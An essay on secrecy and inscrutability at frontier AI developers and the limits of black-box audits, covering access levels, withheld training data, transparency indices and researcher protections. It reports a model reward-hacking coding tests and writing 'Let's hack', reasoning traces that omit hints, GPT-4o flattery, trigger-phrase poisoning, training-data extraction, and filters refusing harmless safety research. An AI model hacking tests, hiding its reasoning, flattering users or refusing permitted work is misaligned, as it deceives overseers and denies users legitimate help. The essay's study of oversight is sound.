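# Secrecy at frontier AI developers and the limits of black-box audits

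## Two meanings of "black box": kept secret and not understood

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work on AI policy call these companies frontier developers. People outside them who want to know whether a model is safe may turn to an audit, a structured outside examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria. An auditor's findings depend on what the developer agrees to show, and frontier developers have come to show less over the years. The findings are also limited because even the people who train a model cannot fully explain why it behaves as it does.

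Both obstacles are called a "black box", an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Scholars of algorithmic accountability, a field that grew up around credit scores, search rankings and criminal risk assessments, used the term mostly for systems that companies kept hidden. In AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, it usually meant a neural network that nobody understands. The two problems need separate names. Secrecy-based opacity means that outsiders cannot examine a system because its owner withholds information. Inscrutability means that nobody, including the owner, can tell from examining a trained network why it acts as it does.

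### The complaint about secret scores

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) made the best-known complaint about secrecy in *The Black Box Society*. He wrote about credit bureaus, search engines, social networks, banks and other firms that score, rank and sort people and websites. These firms collect ever more detail about their customers and disclose almost nothing about what they do with it, which he likened to a one-way mirror. His working paper *The Credit Scoring Conundrum* puts the possible cost of a bad credit score at tens of thousands of dollars, and the book puts it at hundreds of thousands. The borrower cannot learn how the bureau arrived at the score because the formula is a trade secret.

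Pasquale described several ways to keep a black box closed. Real secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep what they know private. Obfuscation buries information in excess material, as when a firm answers a request with 30 million pages. He called the result opacity, and defined it as "remediable incomprehensibility". It is remediable because somebody inside the firm knows the answer, and a court or a regulator could make that person give it. He thought this was particularly true of technology companies. In his account, Google's methods were hard for outsiders to understand mainly because of their scale and the locks and laws that protected them, and only secondarily because of their complexity. He argued that as long as trade secrecy holds, nobody outside can test whether a firm's judgments are valid, honest or fair, and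 errors in the data survive because nobody sees them.

He conceded that there are good reasons for some secrecy, since a government that published its screening criteria would help terrorists evade them. He also doubted that disclosure would be enough, because when regulators made financiers disclose more, the financiers devised more complicated transactions. He proposed limiting complexity and, if necessary, forbidding deals that nobody could explain to an outsider. This is a sensible response to complexity that people create deliberately, but it is less useful when the complexity is inherent in the technology.

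In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and similar systems. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and states. The second arises because most people lack the technical training to read code, even when they have it in front of them. The third comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful, and even an expert with full access would face it.

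*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) builds on Burrell's scheme. Selbst and Barocas note that secrecy has little to do with machine learning as such, since a bank manager can refuse a loan without giving reasons even if no computer is involved. Secrecy also covers two different complaints: people may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know that it exists but not how it works. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word inscrutability for rules so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". Their test is whether a person could run the model in their head, at least in part. A formula that adds up a few factors passes. The test becomes harder to pass as the number of variables grows, and also when the output jumps suddenly or rises and falls erratically as an input increases.

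### What is inside a trained network

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is to say a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software first turns the user's text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network then transforms the numbers it receives and hands the result to the next. In the plainest kind of layer the calculation is

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W is a table of numbers that multiplies it, b is another list that the layer adds, and f is a simple function such as "replace every negative number with zero". The numbers in W and b, across all the layers, are the weights. They stay the same whatever the user types. The intermediate results h are the activations, and they change with every input. At the end of the chain a language model produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the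 chain again.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones and runs the network on training data, which for a language model is mostly an enormous collection of text. A program measures how badly the network predicted each next piece of text. This error is the loss, L. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every single weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

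w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many such steps, the network predicts well. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and someone else who has the weights can use it to undo the refusals.

Whoever has the weights can therefore run the model, calculate every activation exactly, and change anything, but has no translation of the weights into terms a person can understand. Unlike a programmer's code, which has names, comments and separate functions, the weights have no labels. A single behaviour is usually spread over a great many weights, and a single weight plays a part in many behaviours. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers have no specific or precise idea why a model chooses one word over another.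 He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". The developer sets the conditions for growth but does not design the structure that results.

It is also hard to tell which rule a network has learned. Training adjusts a network until its outputs on the training examples are good, and quite different internal rules can produce the same good outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a case in which researchers found that their network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. A network that relied on the lungs might have scored just as well in the same hospital and much better in another. Similarly, a language model that gives honest answers in every test may have learned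 to tell the truth or to say what testers like to hear. Both rules give the same answers wherever testers reward the truth, so the difference would show only in situations the tests missed. This lack of understanding is the sense of "black box" that worried AI safety researchers, and having a copy of the weights does not remove it.

Researchers have devised many methods for explaining networks after the fact, which Rudin harshly criticizes. One method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's classification. In her example, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same picture of a dog look essentially the same. Knowing which parts of an image matter doesn't explain how the network uses them. Rudin advises using models that are simple enough to understand from the start. She has good evidence that this sacrifices little or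 no accuracy when the data are tables of well-chosen facts about people, but nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a general-purpose language model.

### A secret formula and a public network

COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions on bail and parole, shows how a system can be secret without being especially hard to understand. Its maker, Northpointe, collects 137 variables by questionnaire, combines them into a few subscales, and adds those up. According to the company's own documentation, the score for violent reoffending has this form:

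score = − w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance

Anyone could check a defendant's score by hand with the five values of w and the rules for the subscales, but Northpointe does not publish them. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer refused to disclose the "trade secret" algorithm and had not designed it for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held, 7–0, that a judge may consider the score at sentencing, subject to certain limits and cautions.

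Because the formula is secret, outsiders have had to infer it from data. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild parts of it from court records in Broward County, Florida, although they had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind two of the subscales. They reasoned that only the two age terms, age and age at first arrest, can lower a score, so people with no earlier record should have the lowest score possible for their age. For these people the two ages are the same, so if the documentation is right, a plot of those lowest scores against age should be a straight line.

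The score for general reoffending did not fall in a straight line with age. It fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. Either the official description is misleading or one of the researchers' assumptions is wrong, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can settle which. The news organisation ProPublica had concluded that Black defendants get higher scores even after allowing for criminal history, but its analysis assumed that the effect of age was linear. Rudin and colleagues argue that the conclusion does not hold if that assumption is wrong. The public dispute about racial bias in the courts therefore depends partly on a calculation that Northpointe could publish in a few pages.

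GPT-2 is the opposite case. In 2019, OpenAI published the full version of this language model, which has about 1.5 billion weights, and anyone can download it. Researchers have since worked out how small parts of it carry out particular tasks, but nobody can fully explain why it writes what it writes, and OpenAI has no hidden document that would explain it.

Disclosure would settle the argument about COMPAS almost immediately. GPT-2 has already been disclosed, but researchers still have to explain what goes on inside it. Interpretability, the branch of research that attempts this for neural networks, has made real but partial progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why his group had moved to a more pragmatic programme built around tasks on which researchers can test their methods against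 present-day models. A judge who orders a company to hand over its weights still cannot obtain an explanation that the company does not have.

The two conditions can also reinforce each other. Rudin observes that a rival could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated. She also notes that when a complicated model is public, outsiders know its variables and form and can try to take it apart. They may not even be able to query a secret model.

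The leading models of the frontier developers are mostly both secret and inscrutable. Much interpretability research needs a model's weights, or at least its activations, so a developer that doesn't release the weights also decides which outsiders, besides its own staff, may try to understand the model. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging a model often also requires looking at how people made it, including the options they considered and dropped, and only the developer has those records.

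### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out the vocabulary that much of the later debate uses. It took "black", "grey" and "white" from software testing and security, and added two terms of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
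- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations.
- **De facto white-box access:** the auditor can run any white-box analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.
- **White-box access:** the auditor can inspect weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor sees information about development and use, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

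In this vocabulary, "black box" describes the auditor's access to the system, not whether anyone understands it. An auditor could have black-box access to a simple formula, or white-box access to a neural network that its own developers don't understand. Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other levels. One auditor may have detailed training records but only a chat window to the model, while another has the weights and no records.

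## What frontier developers stopped publishing: weights, training data and methods

In 2018, Google released the weights of its language model BERT with a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone with a suitable computer could run BERT, inspect its internals or train it further, so few researchers needed to distinguish levels of access. Frontier developers have since withheld first the weights, then the training data and methods, and, from 2024, the text in which a model works through a problem.

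### Weights

OpenAI took the first step toward withholding weights in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version with about 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It watched for misuse as it released larger versions in May and August, found no strong evidence of any, and published the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released a model of the same size.

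OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. From June 2020, approved customers could send text to OpenAI's servers through an interface and get text back. The interface also returned the probabilities of the most likely next words, so it gave what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. OpenAI still published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3, so outsiders knew a good deal about the model even without its weights.

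Without the weights, an outsider cannot calculate activations or gradients, and can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that service and only within its rules. The developer can also change or withdraw the model at any time, and then nobody outside can repeat earlier experiments. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred research papers had relied on it. OpenAI then chose to keep Codex available to researchers.

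As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep the weights of their leading models private. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of weaker models, such as OpenAI's two gpt-oss models of 2025 and Google's Gemma family. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) states that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and architectures, and names Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models as partial exceptions.

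Most of the strong open models come from China. Stewart (2026) describes the country's AI industry as "heavily open-weight" in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. But Chinese companies do not publish everything. Alibaba, for example, has released many of its Qwen models but kept some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max (2025), on its own servers.

These open models can be dangerous as well as useful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Outsiders can run such a test on an open model, and study its weights, without asking the developer. But the developer cannot recall the model if the result is alarming, because other people already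 have copies.

Open weights also leave a lot hidden. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on the training method, but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is unusual in publishing the weights, data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. But OLMo is well behind the frontier, so researchers still don't have this access to the models they are most worried about.

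### Training data

OpenAI never released the text it used to train GPT-2, but it explained how it collected that text. A program followed links from Reddit posts that other users had given a score of at least three, which yielded about eight million documents. For GPT-3, OpenAI listed five sources and each one's share of the training mix. A filtered copy of much of the web supplied 60%, and the rest came from pages linked on Reddit, Wikipedia, and two collections of books whose titles OpenAI did not disclose.

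Descriptions of training data became much less detailed in 2023. Meta listed seven sources for its first Llama model in February, with a percentage for each. For Llama 2 in July, it said little more than that the data were a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI was just as brief about GPT-4 in March, describing the data as public data, such as text from the internet, and data it had licensed.

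Copyright questions have led to the most lawsuits. Meta's description of the first Llama model mentioned Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied without permission. The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden cited that passage when they sued Meta in July 2023. If Meta had described the first Llama as vaguely as it described Llama 2, the writers would have had to find out about Books3 another way.

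Secrecy about training data also makes test results harder to trust. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, a model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and the direct way to detect it is to compare the test with the training text. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in. OpenAI found the bug after training and considered retraining too expensive, so it measured the overlaps and marked the results it thought doubtful. Outsiders learned of the error because OpenAI disclosed it, and they have no way to find a similar one in a current closed model. They can instead write new questions, which works until those questions leak, or check whether a model can recite an old test word for word, which catches only the most obvious cases.

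An auditor without the training data can measure bias, for instance by comparing a model's answers to speakers of different dialects, but will have trouble finding the cause. Vadlamani and colleagues note that evaluators commonly overlook how developers collect data and whether it represents different social and cultural groups. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a public collection of web text that Google had filtered with a list of forbidden words. They found that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white American English. A developer that knows this can fix the filter, but an auditor who sees only the finished model's mistakes cannot tell whether the developer never collected the text, filtered it out, or trained the model badly later.

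Poisoning is worse in this respect because the attacker wants the fault to stay hidden. The attacker publishes text designed to teach a model a bad response to a trigger phrase, hoping that a developer will train on it. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. A tester who does not know the phrase is very unlikely to type it by chance. Someone with the training data could search it for suspicious documents, although finding 250 among billions would also be hard.

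Training data may also explain more of the progress in AI than model design does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known training recipe and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data let a model reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the computing, while newer recipes cut it to a little over a quarter. The largest models took 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train, about ten million times fewer than a large frontier model, and nobody outside the companies can say whether the ratio between the two savings holds at that scale. If it does, the companies are withholding the part of their work that contributes most to progress.

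### Methods and computing power

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture (the arrangement of its layers), the hardware and amount of computing used to train it, how the data set was built, and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two months later, Google left out the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Such omissions were surprising at first but soon became normal.

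The amount of computing is a good example of what outsiders lost. During training, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that the network reads. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work as that. So training needs about six operations per weight per token, and the total C is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the figure in OpenAI's own paper. For GPT-4 OpenAI published neither N nor D, so an outsider has to estimate both.

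The training method matters because it often explains why a model behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users noticed within days that it flattered them excessively and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update. It later explained that it had begun to reward the model partly for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users could see the flattery without special access, but they could only speculate about the reward because OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI's staff knew what they had changed, so they could find the cause even though the network itself is inscrutable.

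Developers publish results from many of their own safety tests, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that these publications rarely contain enough detail to support firm assurances. Readers often cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper accepts that some details are legitimately confidential and proposes letting independent experts see them.

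### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can be far longer than the answer. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it hid the trace from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek showed the whole trace when it released R1 four months later. Anthropic also showed the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarizing long traces with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced the traces of Gemini 2.5 with summaries the same month.

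A model's reasoning trace can reveal misconduct that its final answer hides. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan first, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". Someone who saw only the code would have had to spot the trick there, which may be difficult in a long program.

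Traces are an incomplete record of what a network does, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. An outsider who reads only a summary may therefore miss both influences that the trace left out and parts of the trace that the summary left out. Only the developer has the full trace and could check the summary against it, which would take minutes.

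### Measuring the trend

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to measure developers' transparency. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which others build products. Developers could earn one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of the training data. About a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing. Another third concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and the rest concern its distribution and use.

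| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The index team searched public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted reports | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Developers' reports, or the team's own search where a developer sent none | 40 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the index team asked developers for reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports, some of which contained information that the company had never published before. Average scores rose by six or seven points in each of the three groups of indicators, which the team took as proof that developers could disclose more. The 2024 average leaves out the five companies that did not send a report, and these may well have been less open.

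A year later, most of the gain had gone. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies tend to publish test results on abilities and risks, but disclose too little about the methods behind them, the involvement of third parties, and the overlap between tests and training data. The results are also hard to reproduce. Scores were among the lowest for training data, computing, and the use and impact of models after release. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to aim for a high one.

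The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed, because the team also revised the indicators for 2025, making some more demanding, and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, Meta was in both editions, and its score fell from 60 to 31, which is probably too large a drop for the new indicators alone to explain. The safest reading is that disclosure was poor in 2023, improved for a time, and was poor again in 2025.

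The index has other limits as a guide for auditors. It measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the practice it describes is good. All indicators count equally, although the training data might be more useful to an auditor than twenty other disclosures. IBM scored 95 in 2025, but its models are far from the frontier. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below average despite publishing the weights of important models, which would help an auditor more than many of the documents that earn points.

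### What outsiders got wrong, and what two disclosures told them

By 2026 the companies themselves had begun to call the secrecy a problem. The online summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reads "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The piece gives internal figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Two further disclosures, in November and December, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their guesses.

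Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The only official hint had suggested larger training runs. Early in 2025, Anthropic had told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ operations but that future models would be much bigger.

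The effect on one estimate shows how outsiders work when a company publishes neither N nor D. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He explained his reasoning in a comment under a post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had started from what Anthropic probably earns on each answer it sells, and assumed how efficiently it uses its chips. This suggested a model that uses about 650 billion weights for each token. He also assumed that Anthropic trained the model on 120 tokens per weight. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

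6 · (650 × 10⁹) · (120 · 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

After Kaplan's statement he lowered the size to about 450 billion weights and the ratio to 60:

6 · (450 × 10⁹) · (60 · 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.7 × 10²⁶

The total falls by a factor of four because the size enters the formula twice. Nesov also had to change his assumptions about how efficiently the chips run and how precisely they store numbers, and his estimate of the hardware fell from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Every figure in both calculations was reasonable, and he could not have determined from public evidence which set was right. He still has only an upper limit to work from, and it applies to "most" models, which are not named. He thinks Anthropic's larger Fable models probably exceed it.

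The error matters for policy. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have governments watch large clusters of chips, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. California's law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. backslashN called Kaplan's statement "really bad news" for such agreements, since a country or company could train a strong model with fewer chips than their designers had assumed, and fewer chips are easier to hide. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the truly dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. This is a reasonable answer, but the figure for Fable is another guess, because only a few companies know the quantities these agreements would depend on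 and everyone else has to infer them from prices.

OpenAI had disclosed a different quantity two weeks earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before fine-tuning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigned to the fourth. Over a long text of n tokens, the loss is

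L = − (1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

OpenAI measured this error for every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

From these few numbers, outsiders could calculate how much pretraining progress had sped up, which they had previously only argued about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The probability p that a typical OpenAI model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the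 speed-up as four to ten times.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also uses the data to reassess earlier models, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Radar Digital reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

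Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the loss began to fall faster. It could mean that AI has started to speed up AI research, which would be a serious warning. In another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of chips available. In that case the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should soon flatten. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the bend is an artefact of the measurement, but OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small, and the models do not all divide text into tokens in the same way.

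Knowing how much computing went into each model would help decide between these explanations. gw is probably right if the loss fell because OpenAI used far more chips; otherwise, OpenAI has found better methods. Raschka asked for the same graph with training operations on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published it. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve and the limit on computing, but Anthropic measured its loss on different text, so nobody can use one company's figures to fill the gaps in the other's.

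## Limits on independent research and models kept inside the company

Outsiders who have no access to a model's weights, training data or a description of how it was trained can still find serious faults by sending it questions and studying the answers. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually began to output its training data instead, including people's names and contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. Within days of publication, users who tried the same request got a warning that it might violate OpenAI's terms. OpenAI had good reason to stop the leak, but outsiders now had to risk their accounts to check whether it had stopped.

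### Testing by permission

Users of a closed model must accept the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, but red-teamers, who test a model by acting as attackers, have to try to do so. Companies need such rules against real attackers. They enforce the rules mostly by suspending accounts, and they often cannot tell a researcher from a criminal by the requests alone.

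The artist Reid Southen lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who had asked o1 about its hidden reasoning that they might lose access to the model. Some were only curious, but a researcher comparing the reasoning with the summary shown to users would have had to ask similar questions.

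Developers can also change a model in the middle of a study. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) reported that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only primes. When they added other numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version could do the task, but the usual guess had changed, and only OpenAI knew what it had altered in the model.

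The filters around a model also cause problems for independent researchers. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's protective policies interfered with independent tests of Claude Fable 5. Scores measured with the filters on may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them, but turning the filters off would mean testing a model that the public cannot use.

These filters block safety researchers too. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, one researcher called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy models. Another, who reviews AI strategy documents, said Fable had refused harmless requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax the cyber safeguards for approved organisations, but a third commenter knew of no equivalent for the safeguards on AI research. According to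 the same discussion, OpenAI gave METR a safeguard-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol for a pre-release evaluation, but Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no such version of Fable.

Programmes for chosen researchers are useful, but the company decides who gets in. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager asked what access each kind of research needs, so that a developer could grant only that much. This is of little use to a researcher whom the company turns down. Evaluators who get special access also have an incentive to stay quiet about it. One participant in the 2026 discussion defended their silence on the grounds that companies dislike having other groups ask for the same access. Others objected that outside evaluators should at least be free to say when they lack access they need.

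### A safe harbor for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting researchers from lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. They took the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for holes in their software and report them responsibly.

The company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research on safety, security or trustworthiness, even if the research broke the terms of service. In return, the researcher would follow the usual disclosure rules, such as telling the company first and giving it time to fix the problem. Several developers had already made this promise for conventional security research. But Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either company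 depended on its goodwill for protection.

The protection for accounts would work differently, because a company has to be able to block people who misuse its model. A researcher would apply to an independent reviewer, for example at a university or non-profit. If the reviewer approved the project, the company would not suspend the account for work within the rules. A researcher who lost an account anyway could appeal to someone independent. Having independent reviewers approve projects would also stop companies from choosing only friendly testers.

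An open letter supporting the proposal appeared in March 2024 with more than 100 signatures, and the number later passed 350. The signatories included the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Deborah Raji, a specialist in auditing algorithms. They addressed it to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Midjourney, among others. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. This was a real concession, but it did little about suspended accounts. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption under copyright law for this kind of research, largely because the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the statute the office could relax.

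*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), published a year after the first proposal, examines how outsiders report the flaws they find. It notes that researchers often don't know whom to tell. Many companies' reward schemes cover conventional security holes but not, say, a prompt that makes a model give dangerous medical advice. And because developers use similar methods and data, a trick that works on one developer's model may well work on those of its rivals, who never hear of it. The paper therefore recommends a standard report form recording the version of the system, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company affected.

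A safe harbor would have helped Southen, but it would not have revealed anything about Midjourney's training data, because it protects the access a researcher already has and does not grant deeper access.

### What staff may say

Employees know much more than users do, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can say. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most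 former employees from the promise.

Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They all asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

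California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this complaint. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a superior, even if no other law has been broken. But it mainly covers employees whose job is to handle the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming has weaker protection. It also does not cover disclosures to the press.

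### The months before release

Before a model is released, outsiders may be unable to query it at all. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. It also describes a later period when competition pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them.

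Anthropic's Mythos models were an exception to that pattern. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (June 2026), Anthropic's staff had been using a first version since 24 February. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's account that Anthropic limited the models to a small group of cyber defence partners until June because it wanted stronger safeguards against hacking before general release. Amodei thought the company had lost much of a lead of several months because of this delay.

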